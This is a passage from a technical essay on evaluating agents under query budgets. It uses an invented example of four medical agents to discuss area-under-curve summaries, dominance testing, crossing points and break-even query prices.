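With straight lines between the tested points, the area equals the expected return when every budget from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A hospital that has a better idea of its funding can use its own probabilities instead. Suppose it has a 50% chance of a grant for 10 evaluations, a 30% chance of one for 20 and a 20% chance of one for 50. A's expected return is then $0.5\times 60+0.3\times 62+0.2\times 64=61.4$ cures, compared with 54.9 for C and 50.0 for B. This calculation is no harder than the trapezoid rule, and it makes the assumption about budgets explicit.

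An average like this is for someone who must choose an agent before knowing the budget. A hospital that already knows its budget should compare the agents' returns at that budget and ignore the area. With the weights above, B averages 70.0 cures, while picking the best agent at each budget (A at 0 and 10, C at 20, B at 50 and 100) averages 75.3, or 5.3 more.

The weights can't change the order of two agents whose curves never cross. A is above D at every tested budget, so A has the larger area for any positive weights, as long as both agents get the same weights and their starting levels aren't subtracted. When curves cross, the weights can decide the order. This is awkward for Zhan and Chan's argument. They wanted an area because the best method changes with the budget, which happens only when curves cross.

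### How the range and the axis change the order

The table below gives several summaries of the same returns.

| Range and axis | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100, linear | 62.25 | 70.0 | 62.20 | 55.75 |
| 0 to 50, linear | 60.0 | 55.0 | 57.4 | 50.5 |
| 0 to 100, ln(1 + budget) | 56.2 | 46.2 | 49.5 | 43.6 |
| 0 to 100, ln(10 + budget) | 59.3 | 56.6 | 55.8 | 49.5 |
| Plain average of the five returns | 58.2 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 48.4 |

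B comes first only on the linear axis from 0 to 100. Ending the range at 50 moves B from first to third, because it removes the budgets at which B is far ahead. If straight lines join the tested points, B overtakes A once the range extends past about 64 evaluations. A researcher could therefore make A win by ending the plot at 60, or B by ending it at 70, and either plot would look reasonable.

A logarithmic axis has a similar effect. It is a natural choice when the tested budgets grow by a constant factor, and it suits someone who thinks doubling from 5 to 10 evaluations matters about as much as doubling from 50 to 100. But it moves most of the weight to small budgets. On the axis $\ln(1+\text{budget})$, budgets from 0 to 10 evaluations take up 52% of the width, compared with 10% on a linear axis, while budgets from 50 to 100 take up 15%, compared with 50%.

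The 1 is there because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Any positive number would work, but using 10 instead moves B ahead of C.

A plain average of the five returns gives each tested budget a weight of 20%, so the experimenter still sets the weights by choosing which budgets to test. Adding runs at 5 and 15 evaluations would give small budgets more weight.

The trapezoid rule is less sensitive to the choice of budgets, but the choice still affects the result. Without the runs at 20 evaluations, C's area over the full range would fall from 62.20 to 59.45, because a straight line from 10 to 50 passes well below the bend in C's curve. A's area would fall by only 0.2.

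Two agents can also have nearly equal areas even when one is better at most budgets. C cures more patients than A at every budget above about 19, which is four fifths of the range, but A is so far ahead at the smallest budgets that its area is 0.05 cures larger. A study that ranked the agents by area would therefore place A above C.

Converting areas to ranks makes this worse. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (Werner, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) combines results across data sets mainly by averaging ranks. This avoids adding up accuracies from tasks of very different difficulty, but here the gap of 0.05 cures between A and C would count as one place, the same as the gap of 7.75 between B and A.

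### Fixing the range in advance

Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the area depends on the budget, and they set the budget by rule so that nobody can pick one that favours certain methods. For each data set, the range ends as soon as either some method reaches 99% of the accuracy of a model trained on all the labels, or the best method has improved accuracy by less than 2% over the last 20% of the iterations. Both rules exclude an idealised method that chooses examples by checking them against the test data. The resulting budgets range from 40 to 10,000 labels. They compute the area as the plain average of the accuracy at each iteration, which works here because the iterations are evenly spaced.

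Fixing a rule beforehand is better than choosing the range after seeing the curves, but the rule can still favour some methods. A rule based only on the current leader's progress can end the comparison before a slow starter catches up. If 2% means two patients out of 100, the rule about slow improvement would end the medical comparison at 15 evaluations or earlier. A leads at a budget of 15, and straight lines between the tested points give it only 0.6 more cures over the last three evaluations. C doesn't overtake A until about 19 evaluations, and B doesn't overtake A until about 29.

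The medical trial's budget range has a natural upper end, since there are 100 patients and nobody needs to evaluate the same patient twice. Where there is no such limit, the upper end can be the largest budget users would realistically have. The lower end also matters, and active-learning curves usually have no budget of zero because they begin with a starting set of labelled examples.

Sometimes a method can't stop at exactly the chosen budget. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025), on detecting objects in three dimensions from a single camera, compares methods that request labels for single objects with methods that request labels for whole images, which may contain many objects. It measures every method's budget use in objects. If a method goes over the target budget, the paper interpolates its score at the target. If a method stops short, the paper extends its last score to the end of the range. This extension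 is also fair to an agent that chooses to stop asking, because an agent that is allowed 100 queries but uses only 40 would presumably have the same return at any limit above 40.

### What areas have shown in active learning

*Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* reports areas for three ranges of label budgets on MIO-TCD, a set of images of road users in 11 classes. The scores below are areas in percentage points of balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, however rare. They are for models trained from scratch and include the standard deviation over three runs.

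| Query method | Low: 55 to 550 labels | Medium: 275 to 2,750 | High: 1,100 to 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADGE | 35.4 ± 0.4 | 46.9 ± 1.5 | 66.1 ± 0.8 |
| BALD | 32.5 ± 1.6 | 48.3 ± 0.9 | 68.8 ± 1.0 |
| Core-Set | 35.1 ± 1.3 | 46.8 ± 1.8 | 71.0 ± 0.6 |
| Random | 35.1 ± 1.5 | 45.6 ± 1.4 | 60.7 ± 1.2 |

BADGE selects examples that are informative and different from one another, BALD selects examples whose labels would reveal most about the model, and Core-Set selects examples that together cover the data well. BADGE leads in the low column, BALD in the medium column, and Core-Set in the high column. BADGE is only 0.3 points ahead of Core-Set and random choice, well within their spread, and BALD's lead is also doubtful. Core-Set's lead is much clearer, and so is the reversal between BADGE and BALD, with BADGE 2.9 points ahead at low budgets and 2.7 behind at high ones.

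Three runs is a small sample. Werner and colleagues ran one method 100 times on a single data set, then drew small groups of those runs to imitate published experiments. In some groups of three or five runs, the method did worse than random choice, although it did better on average over all 100 runs. The researchers settled on 50 runs per experiment.

The budget may not explain the whole reversal either. The three columns come from separate experiments with different starting sets and batch sizes, and the high-range experiment also used a different learning rate. When the same researchers pretrained the models on unlabelled images, the pattern mostly disappeared. BADGE then had the largest area at low and high budgets and was half a point behind the leader in between. An area from one budget range therefore seems to be poor evidence about another.

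Areas and final scores can also favour different methods within the same budget range. Lüth and colleagues report both for ACDC, a set of heart scans. They use the Dice score, which measures the overlap between a predicted outline and the correct one. Over budgets of up to 450 labelled patches, a simple baseline that chooses most of its patches near the structures of interest had the largest area, 87.86 ± 0.33. Predictive Entropy, which picks the patches where the model is least certain, had an area of 87.65 ± 0.27. At the final budget, Predictive Entropy scored higher, with 90.52 ± 0.06 against the baseline's 89.94 ± 0.09. The difference in area is within the spread over four seeds, but the difference in final score is several times its own spread.

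The weights help explain this. Each of these curves has five evenly spaced budgets, so the trapezoid rule gives the last one only an eighth of the weight. It gives another eighth to the starting budget, where every method's labels are chosen the same way and any difference is noise. Predictive Entropy generally improves late, which adds little to its area. The final score is a better measure for someone who is certain to label all 450 patches.

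A curve can even fall without the area showing it. On abdominal scans with few labels, BALD's area was 38.69 and its final score was 34.05. Because the area is an average over the curve, it can exceed the final score only if the curve was higher earlier, so the models must have become worse at some point as labels were added. Lüth and colleagues found that models trained this way had trouble with small organs and sometimes missed one completely. They recommend reading the area together with the final score, a count of significant wins at each budget and a measure of annotation effort.

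*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares BudgetAPO and GEPA, two programs that search for better instructions to give a language model.

| Calls allowed | 100 | 250 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BudgetAPO | 68.4 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| GEPA | 66.6 | 67.1 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 71.9 |

The trapezoid rule gives BudgetAPO an area of 71.2 and GEPA 69.3. BudgetAPO's clear lead is a fair summary for anyone with a budget of a few hundred calls, but at 1,000 calls GEPA has caught up. It is uncertain whether GEPA is ahead, because its score is only 0.3 points higher and three BudgetAPO runs at the two largest budgets stopped early without producing any candidates. Leaving those runs out reduces the gap to 0.2. A reader with a budget of 1,000 calls who saw only the areas would wrongly expect BudgetAPO to lead by nearly two points.

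Reporting several areas is a compromise between reporting one area and reporting the whole curve. *BoSS* (2026) divides a curve of 20 labelling rounds into low, middle and high segments and gives an area for each. For the medical agents, with segments of 0 to 20, 20 to 50 and 50 to 100 evaluations, A leads the low segment with 55.5, and B leads the other two with 67.5 and 85.0. These areas are much more informative than a single one, but they don't show that C is the best agent at a budget of 20, because C leads none of the segments.

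### Hand's criticism of another area

A similar argument took place over a much more widely used area, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose a medical test gives each patient a score, and doctors treat everyone above some threshold as ill. If they raise the threshold, they miss more ill patients, and if they lower it, they wrongly flag more healthy people. The ROC curve plots the share of ill patients caught against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is popular because nobody has to choose a threshold or decide how serious each kind of mistake is.

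Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, repeated the known objection that when two ROC curves cross, the test with the larger area may be worse at almost every threshold anyone would use. This is the problem with A and C. Hand considered a second objection more fundamental. A test's best threshold depends on how serious it is to miss an ill patient relative to raising a false alarm. If doctors always use the best threshold, the area amounts to an average loss over many possible values of this ratio, and the weight on each value depends on how that test's own scores are distributed. Missing an ill patient may in effect count as five times as serious as a false alarm for one test and twice as serious for another. Hand compared this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on the people's heights.

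Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming that doctors always find the best threshold. They supposed instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen patient, and that all relative costs (adjusted for how common the illness is) are equally likely. The expected loss is then

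$$\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2}+\frac14,$$

where AUC is the area under the ROC curve. The same formula holds for every test, so ranking tests by area is consistent. The price of this defence is an odd picture of how people use tests. Even a perfect test has an expected loss of 1/4, because a threshold chosen at random is often a bad one. For people who do choose good thresholds, Flach and colleagues recommend a different area, taken under a curve of loss against cost, which treats all costs alike.

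The area under a budget curve avoids Hand's deeper objection if every agent's curve uses the same range, axis and tested budgets, because the weights are then the same for every agent, though they may be wrong for a particular hospital. The weights differ between agents if someone ends each curve where that agent levels off, or plots return against queries used instead of queries allowed. An agent that never asks more than 40 times would then be averaged over 0 to 40 queries, while the others are averaged over 0 to 100.

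Hand's objection also applies when the hospital pays for each evaluation and can choose its own budget. At a price of 0.3 cures per evaluation, the best of the tested budgets is 10 for A and 50 for B. Because the same price corresponds to different budgets for different agents, weighting budgets equally means weighting prices unequally. In that case, it is better to take the area over prices.

Hand advised researchers to state the weights they want whenever they have an opinion about them, and also to report a standard measure so that others can compare results. The same advice works equally well for budgets.

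### What to print beside an area

An area is most useful when there are too many curves to inspect one by one, or when the user really doesn't know the budget and has to commit to an agent anyway. It also makes it harder to advertise a method on the strength of one lucky budget. A reader can interpret it only with the following information:

- the lowest and highest budgets, and why the range ends where it does;
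- the axis, including any constant inside a logarithm;
- the budgets tested, and the rule for filling the gaps between them;
- whether the figure is divided by the width of the range, and whether the starting level has been subtracted;
- the treatment of agents that stop early or overshoot;
- the number of seeds and the spread of the area across them, with the area calculated separately for each seed if the seeds match across budgets;
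- the mean return at every tested budget, and the budgets at which the leader changes.

When space is short, the returns at each budget are the most important figures to keep, because readers can use them to calculate an area with any weights. For the medical agents, this note would be enough, with the table of returns directly below it: "Average cures over budgets of 0 to 100 evaluations are 70.0 for B, 62.25 for A, 62.20 for C and 55.75 for D, calculated with the trapezoid rule on a linear axis through 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A leads up to about 19 evaluations, C from there to about 32, and B above that."

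## Testing whether one agent is better at every budget

One agent *dominates* another if its return is at least as high at every budget and higher at one or more. Among the medical agents, A dominates D because it cures more patients at all five budgets, and C also dominates D. Neither agent dominates in any other pair, because their curves cross. The curves for A and C cross near 19 evaluations, A and B near 29, B and C near 32, and B and D at 20.

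Economists have long used a similar idea, stochastic dominance, to compare uncertain prospects. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a partial order, which leaves a pair of prospects unranked if their curves cross. When one prospect does dominate, everyone who prefers more to less should choose it. Dominance between budget curves likewise holds for every user, whatever their budget. But a budget curve shows only mean returns, so a hospital worried about unusually bad runs also needs to know how much the runs vary.

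### Dropping an agent before anyone sets a price

Dominance also settles the choice for users who pay per query. Suppose that every agent uses all the queries it is allowed and that the user can pick each agent's budget. Write $G_A(b)$ for A's return at budget $b$, and $V_A(c)$ for A's best net return at query price $c$, which is the largest value of $G_A(b)-cb$ over all budgets. If $b^*$ is D's best budget at that price, then

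$$\begin{aligned}V_D(c)&=G_D(b^*)-c\,b^*\\&\le G_A(b^*)-c\,b^*\\&\le V_A(c).\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because A dominates D, and the third because A may have a better budget than $b^*$. So A's net return is at least as high as D's at every price, and the hospital can drop D without first deciding what an evaluation is worth.

If agents can stop early, the second line also requires A to use no more queries than D. Suppose both have a budget of 50 queries, and A uses all 50 while D uses only 5. At a price of 0.1 cures per query, this subtracts 5 cures from A's return and 0.5 from D's, so A could cure one more patient than D and still have the lower net return.

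However, an agent can have the higher net return at every price without dominating. Imagine a fifth agent, E, that cures one patient more than C at every budget except 10, where it cures one fewer. E doesn't dominate C, but its best net return is higher at every price because 10 is never C's best budget. At prices below 1.9 cures, C does better with 20 evaluations than with 10, and at prices above 1.5 it does better with none. (C's return at 10 lies below the upper concave hull of its curve.) A hospital with a grant for exactly 10 evaluations should still choose C over E.

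An agent that is behind only at small budgets isn't dominated, and dropping it early is risky. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), which presents a database of learning curves, tests successive halving. This procedure compares many learning algorithms on a little data, drops the weaker ones and gives the rest more data. The procedure almost always picked the best or second-best algorithm among those whose curves rarely cross, but among those whose curves often cross, it missed both in about 80% of cases when the first comparison used only 16 training examples.

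### Queries needed to reach a target

The comparisons so far give each agent's return at a fixed budget. Agents can also be compared by how many queries each needs to reach a fixed return. On a plot of return against budget, this means reading along a horizontal line instead of a vertical one. The table gives these query counts for the medical agents, again using straight lines between the tested points and rounding fractions up.

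| Agent | 40 cures | 60 cures | 65 cures | 80 cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 100 | not reached |
| B | 13 | 26 | 32 | 50 |
| C | 7 | 18 | 35 | not reached |
| D | 10 | 50 | not reached | not reached |

For a target of 60, A needs the fewest evaluations, but only B reaches 80.

Hansen and colleagues prefer the horizontal reading for numerical optimisation because it is clear what it means for one program to be seven times faster than another, whereas a solution with half the error may be slightly harder to find or enormously harder. Their objection to the vertical reading is weaker when the return is a number of cures, because five more cures are worth having however hard the problem is. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) notes in favour of fixed budgets that every real computation has one, while a fixed target leaves the experimenter to decide what to do with runs that never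 reach it.

A run that ends before reaching the target gives only a lower bound on the evaluations needed. If agent A has not reached 80 cures after 100 evaluations, it needs more than 100, if it can reach 80 at all. Leaving out the failed runs would make an unreliable agent look fast. Hansen and colleagues instead simulate restarts. They draw recorded runs at random until they draw a successful one, then add up the evaluations used in all of them. This makes sense only when the agent can start again, as a program can but a hospital that has already treated its patients cannot.

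The count also depends on whether it comes from the mean curve or from separate runs. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025), on active learning with a limited budget, plots the number of labels each seed needed to reach a target accuracy, along with the mean over seeds. This mean generally differs from the budget at which the mean curve reaches the target.

When the curves never fall, an agent that dominates under one reading also dominates under the other. If A's return is at least D's at every budget, then any budget that gets D to a target also gets A there, so A never needs more queries. Conversely, if A never needs more queries than D to reach any target, then at any budget A has already reached D's return at that budget. Because A's curve never falls, its return there is still at least D's.

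The last step fails for an agent that gets worse with more queries, which can happen when an agent follows bad advice. Such an agent might reach 60 cures with fewer queries than D and then fall below D, and counting the queries needed to reach 60 cures would not show the fall.

### Noise and separate intervals

The returns in the invented example are exact, but real returns are estimated from a limited number of runs. Suppose each figure were instead the mean of 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 6 cures between runs. The difference between two agents at one budget would have a standard error of about 1.9 cures. A leads D by 15, 20, 7, 4 and 3 cures at the five budgets, so its lead at 100 evaluations is in doubt.

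The usual plot puts a separate 95% interval around each mean. If the two agents' intervals are far apart at four budgets but overlap at the fifth, they don't establish dominance, because D could be better at the fifth. Scanning the plot for budgets at which one agent wins is also unreliable, because the 95% applies to each interval separately. If the errors at the five budgets are independent, the chance that all five of an agent's intervals contain the true mean is $0.95^5$, or 77%.

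*Simultaneous bands* solve the scanning problem because they are wide enough to contain the whole curve, at every tested budget, with 95% probability. The simplest method divides the permitted error among the budgets, so with five budgets each interval has to be a 99% interval. A bootstrap usually gives narrower bands. The experimenter draws seeds at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between the two curves, and records its largest deviation from the original difference, measured in standard errors. After a few thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of these deviations sets the width of the band. *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition* (2024) uses a bootstrap for both pointwise intervals and simultaneous bands.

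In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared two text classifiers by plotting the best score found against the number of settings tried. Two samples of 25 trials gave contradictory answers on whether one classifier ever beat the other, and without confidence bands the estimated curves gave no sign of this problem. They tentatively suggest calling the evidence strong if the two bands don't overlap for a substantial part of the curve, fair if each band excludes the other's estimate, and weak if only one does. The bootstrap works badly for these best-score curves, but it is a standard tool for means.

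### A test for superiority at every budget

To show that A beats D at every tested budget, the experimenter should start from the null hypothesis that A fails to beat D at at least one of them. The experimenter then tests each budget separately at the 5% level and rejects the null only if all five results are significant. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to Berger in 1982.

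The five tests don't need a correction for multiple testing. If the null is true, there is some budget at which A isn't better. Falsely claiming that A is better at every budget requires an error at that budget, which has at most a 5% chance of happening, however many other tests there are. A study that tries many pairs of agents does need a correction for the number of pairs, because a success for any one pair would count as a finding.

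The drawback is low power. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the chance that all five do is 33%. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) therefore adjusts the power of each test and keeps the significance level unchanged. To guarantee 80% power overall with five budgets, each test needs 96% power.

In the example, the result depends on the smallest lead. A's smallest lead over D is 3 cures, at 100 evaluations. This is 1.58 standard errors, just short of the 1.69 needed in a one-sided test, so the test doesn't establish that A dominates D. C's smallest lead over D is 5 cures, or 2.6 standard errors, so C passes. If the hospital had planned to test only C against D, this result would be enough to drop D.

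Many published tests of stochastic dominance instead take dominance as the null hypothesis. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) points out that failing to reject this null shows only a lack of evidence against dominance. An experiment with three noisy runs would rarely reject it. But as Arnold and colleagues describe, rejecting the hypothesis that an established option dominates a new one is useful, because it shows that the new one has some advantage and deserves consideration.

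None of these tests covers the budgets between the tested ones, but we can sometimes fill the gaps without assuming straight lines. If neither curve falls as the budget grows, and A's return at the lower end of a gap is at least D's at the upper end, then A can't be behind D anywhere in that gap. If the means are exact, A meets this condition in all four gaps. For example, A cures 62 patients with 20 evaluations, while D cures only 60 with 50. C doesn't meet it between 0 and 10 evaluations, because C cures 30 patients with none and D cures 40 with 10. D could rise quickly after its first few evaluations and briefly overtake C, so runs at a budget of 5 would be useful.

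### Running both agents on the same seeds

Comparing the agents seed by seed, as Shihab and colleagues did, can make the test much more sensitive. For $n$ seeds, Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the estimated difference as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{paired})=\operatorname{Var}(\text{independent})-\frac{2}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0),$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the two results on the same seed. If a seed that is good for one agent tends to be good for the other, the covariance is positive and pairing helps. If the results are unrelated, it makes no difference to the variance, and if a good seed for one tends to be bad for the other, it does harm.

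Sharma ran a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 random seeds for both. In one version, the estimated effect on a standard measure of wealth inequality was −0.039. Pairing the runs by seed gave a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027, while treating them as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

The correlation between paired results there was 0.96, which is unusually high. In the medical example, a correlation of 0.6 would reduce the standard error from 1.9 to 1.2 cures. A's lead of 3 cures at 100 evaluations would then be 2.5 standard errors, and A would pass the test against D. Without pairing, the same precision would take 50 runs per agent instead of 20.

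A shared seed helps only if it gives both agents the same conditions. If one random number generator supplies both the patients and the agents' own random choices, one extra query can change every later patient. Separate generators avoid this. Pairing is different from repeating an experiment under one fixed set of conditions. Werner and colleagues decided against holding more of their experiment constant to save runs, because examples chosen for one model may not suit the same model with a different random starting point.

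### How precisely a crossing can be located

A small error in either curve can move their crossing a long way if the curves have similar slopes there. The standard error of the crossing budget is roughly the standard error of the difference between the curves divided by the slope of that difference. Near the crossing of B and C, the difference changes by about 0.77 cures per evaluation, so an error of 2 cures in the difference would move the crossing by only about 2.6 evaluations.

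A and C are much harder to compare. C leads A by only 2 cures at budgets of 20 and 50, and by 3 at 100. If the true difference were 2.5 cures more favourable to A at every budget, C would overtake A at 75 evaluations instead of 19.

Other fields have the same difficulty. Baldi Antognini and Verme (2026), in *A Toolkit for the Study of Treatment-Effect Discontinuities*, simulated pairs of outcome distributions with known crossings. With 1,000 observations, their method found a steep crossing in 94% of simulations, but found a crossing with a slope 3.5 times smaller in only 22%. When the true curves didn't cross, it still reported a crossing in 14%. For survival curves in clinical trials, McAndrew, Redfors and colleagues (2018), in *Crossing points in survival analysis sensitively depend on system conditions*, found that a 10% error in one parameter of one curve could cause an error of up to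 100% in the crossing time.

A bootstrap gives an interval for the crossing budget:

1. Draw seeds with replacement, keeping both agents' results at every budget for each seed drawn. If each budget had its own seeds, draw separately at each.
2. Recalculate the mean curves and find where they cross.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the crossings.

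Some resampled curves will cross more than once or not at all. The report should give the share of these curves, because leaving them out makes the crossing look more certain than it is. The interval also does not account for any error from drawing straight lines between tested budgets.

Flat crossings are probably common at large budgets. In one set of image experiments, *BoSS* found large differences between query methods when labels were few and smaller ones when they were plentiful. Mistakes about flat crossings matter least, because the two agents have similar returns on both sides of the crossing.

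### When the result is inconclusive

When a comparison is inconclusive, the report should still give the estimated difference at each budget with its simultaneous band, and identify the unresolved budgets. For A and C, 20 independent runs would give a band of about 5 cures on either side of the estimate. A would be clearly ahead at budgets of 0 and 10, and the other budgets would be unresolved. These results wouldn't be enough to establish that the two curves cross, since that requires each agent to be clearly ahead at some budget. B and C easily meet this requirement, with C ahead by 9 cures at 20 evaluations and B ahead by 14 at 50.

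It also helps to report how much worse the apparently better agent could be. Without pairing, A just failed the test against D, but the one-sided 95% lower limit on its lead is −0.2 cures at 100 evaluations and above zero at the other budgets. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that dropping D loses at most 0.2 cures at any tested budget. By the same proof about prices, the loss in net return is also at most 0.2 cures at any price. Few hospitals would pay for more runs to resolve a difference that small. A study can also choose an acceptable shortfall in advance. This is the only practical approach if two agents have equal returns at some budget, because neither can then be better at every budget.

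Another option is to measure how close one agent comes to dominating the other. *Almost Dominance* (2023) constructs bootstrap intervals for this kind of measure. One version is the share of the area between the two curves where the supposedly better agent is behind. For B against D, this share is about 5%, all of it below 20 evaluations. The figure depends on the range of budgets, and a small share doesn't make B the better choice for a hospital that can run only 10 evaluations.

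Experimenters who add runs in batches shouldn't repeat an ordinary test after each batch until it succeeds. Arnold and colleagues show in simulations that standard tests of stochastic dominance produce too many false positives when used this way, and they provide a test that remains valid whenever the experimenter stops. Experimenters can instead fix the number of seeds beforehand.

### Why curves cross

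The best-studied explanation comes from active learning. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argued in *Active Learning on a Budget* that a learner with a small label budget should ask about typical examples, while one with a large budget should ask about unusual or confusing ones.

Their mathematical model divides the data into an easy region and a hard region. In one example, 80% of the data is easy, and the error there falls as $e^{-m_1}$ after $m_1$ labels. In the hard region it falls ten times more slowly, as $e^{-0.1m_2}$. If $m$ labels have been spread in proportion to the data, one more label reduces the total error by about

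$$0.8\,e^{-0.8m}\ \text{in the easy region}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.02\,e^{-0.02m}\ \text{in the hard one.}$$

At first, a label in the easy region is 40 times as useful as one in the hard region. But more labels in the easy region soon add little, and beyond about 4.7 labels it is better to query the hard region. A method that always favours one region will therefore be ahead at some budgets and behind at others.

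Hacohen and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. They also tested a rival explanation, that a model with few labels can't tell which examples are confusing. They used a second network, trained on all the labels, to estimate how confusing each example was, and choosing the most confusing ones still did badly at low budgets.

Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, support this account and add a middle stage. No method led at every budget on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A method that picks typical examples led by about 2 percentage points up to 5,000 labels. Methods that spread their choices widely did better from there to about 25,000, and methods that use the model's uncertainty led beyond about 30,000. The last stage began at 11,000 labels instead of 37,900 when the model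 started with features learned from unlabelled images. This may be why pretraining mostly removed the reversal between query methods on the MIO-TCD traffic images. The shift also means that a crossing budget measured with one model is a poor guide to the crossing budget for another.

Crossings aren't inevitable, because an agent can change its strategy as its budget grows. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) presents a method that shifts gradually from typical to uncertain examples, and reports that it beat every other method tested at both low and high budgets on several image collections. Machnio and colleagues included the same method in their comparison and found it strongest in the middle and later stages, but the typical-example method was still ahead at the start. So one method may be able to beat the rest at every budget, but the evidence for this one is mixed. There is less evidence outside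 image classification. A review of materials research, *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery* (2026), found early signs of the same pattern but little systematic testing.

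## Pricing queries and finding where the ranking changes

None of A, B and C dominates the others, so a hospital that pays for each evaluation has to rank them by net return. The order depends on the query price.

There are three ways to measure the effect of a new query price. The first is to keep the existing results and charge the new price for each query. The second is to let the user pick each agent's best budget at the new price. The third is to tell the agents the new price and run them again. Only the third always needs new runs. The three methods can rank the same agents differently.

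### Charging a different price for the same behaviour

If an agent earned a return of $G$ with $q$ queries, its net return at price $c$ is $G-cq$. Plotted against the price, this is a straight line that starts at $G$ and falls by $q$ for every unit of price. The line is exact if the agent would have behaved the same way at any price; otherwise it shows only the net return its original behaviour would have earned.

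Two agents have the same net return where their lines cross. Setting $G_1-cq_1$ equal to $G_2-cq_2$ and solving for $c$ gives the *break-even price*:

$$c^*=\frac{G_1-G_2}{q_1-q_2}.$$

B cures 80 patients with 50 evaluations, and A cures 60 with 10. The break-even price is $(80-60)/(50-10)$, or 0.5 cures per evaluation. Below that price, B's 20 extra cures are worth more than its 40 extra evaluations. Since an evaluation costs £5,000, a price of 0.5 cures per evaluation corresponds to a health service that would pay £10,000 for a cure.

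If the agent with more queries has the lower return, the formula gives a negative number, so no positive price changes the order. If both agents used the same number of queries, the lines are parallel and the price doesn't affect the order.

The formula works for any additive cost, such as tokens. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested a language model with and without permission to search for more evidence before answering. On 400 questions, permission to search raised the share of correct answers from 69.38% to 73.56% and the average number of tokens from 1,069 to 6,829. The gain was 4.18 percentage points for 5,760 more tokens, so the break-even price is about 0.73 points per thousand tokens. The benchmark uses prices of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 points per thousand tokens. The model with permission to search scores higher at the first three prices and lower at the last two,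 so those scores alone would show only that the ranking changes somewhere between 0.5 and 1.

### Choosing the best budget at each price

A user who controls the budget would change it when the price changes. As in the proof about dominance, an agent's best net return at price $c$ is

$$V(c)=\max_b\,\bigl[G(b)-cb\bigr],$$

where $G(b)$ is its return at budget $b$. The table gives this figure for the four medical agents, with the best budget in brackets.

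| Price | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 (100) | 90 (100) | 68 (100) | 62 (100) |
| 0.1 | 60 (20) | 80 (100) | 62 (20) | 55 (50) |
| 0.3 | 57 (10) | 65 (50) | 58 (20) | 49 (20) |
| 0.45 | 55.5 (10) | 57.5 (50) | 55 (20) | 46 (20) |
| 0.52 | 54.8 (10) | 54 (50) | 53.6 (20) | 44.6 (20) |
| 1 | 50 (10) | 35 (20) | 44 (20) | 35 (20) |
| 2 | 40 (0 or 10) | 20 (0) | 30 (0) | 25 (0) |

Between prices of 0.2 and 0.83, A does best with 10 evaluations, C with 20 and B with 50. Three break-even prices fall in this range. A overtakes C at $4/10=0.4$, A overtakes B at $20/40=0.5$, and C overtakes B at $16/30\approx 0.533$. The order of the three is therefore:

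- B, C, A below 0.4;
- B, A, C from 0.4 to 0.5;
- A, B, C from 0.5 to 0.533;
- A, C, B above 0.533.

D is last until the price reaches 0.83. From there to 1.5 it ties with B, because both cure 55 patients with 20 evaluations, and above 1.5 it moves ahead of B. D stops querying at a price of 1.5, C at 1.7, B at 1.75 and A at 2. From 2 upward no agent gains by querying, so the ranking is the same as at a budget of zero.

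A break-even price is correct only if it is computed from the budgets that the agents would have near that price. Comparing A at 10 evaluations with B at 100 gives a break-even price of $30/90$, or 0.33. But at that price B does better with 50 evaluations than with 100, and with 50 it is well ahead of A.

The best net return never rises with the price, because every line in the maximum is flat or slopes downward. It is also convex, which means that it falls steeply at first and then levels off. To prove this, take a price $c=tc_1+(1-t)c_2$ between two others, and let $b$ be the best budget at $c$. Then

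$$\begin{aligned}V(c)&=t\,[G(b)-c_1b]+(1-t)\,[G(b)-c_2b]\\&\le t\,V(c_1)+(1-t)\,V(c_2),\end{aligned}$$

because $b$ may not be the best budget at $c_1$ or $c_2$. The slope of the curve at any price is minus the best budget there, so convexity also means that a rise in price never makes it worth buying more queries.

An agent's best net return is a convex function of the query price, so it can be bounded at prices where nobody has calculated it. B's best net return is 90 at a price of 0 and 35 at a price of 1, so at 0.5 it is at most 62.5, the average of the two. It is at least 45, because B's 55 cures from 20 evaluations would be worth 55 − 10 = 45 at that price. B's actual best net return at 0.5 is 55.

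Untested budgets can distort these results, because the maximum covers only the budgets tested. For example, B also cures 75 patients with 40 evaluations. Adding that result leaves the break-even price between A and B at 0.5 but raises the one between B and C from 0.533 to 0.55.

Picking an agent's highest result from several noisy ones also overstates its score. At a price of 0.2, A nets 58 cures with either 10 or 20 evaluations. If each mean came from 20 separate runs with a standard deviation of 6 cures, the higher of the two means would average 58.8. Choosing the budget with half of the runs and scoring it with the other half removes this bias.

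### Why C never leads

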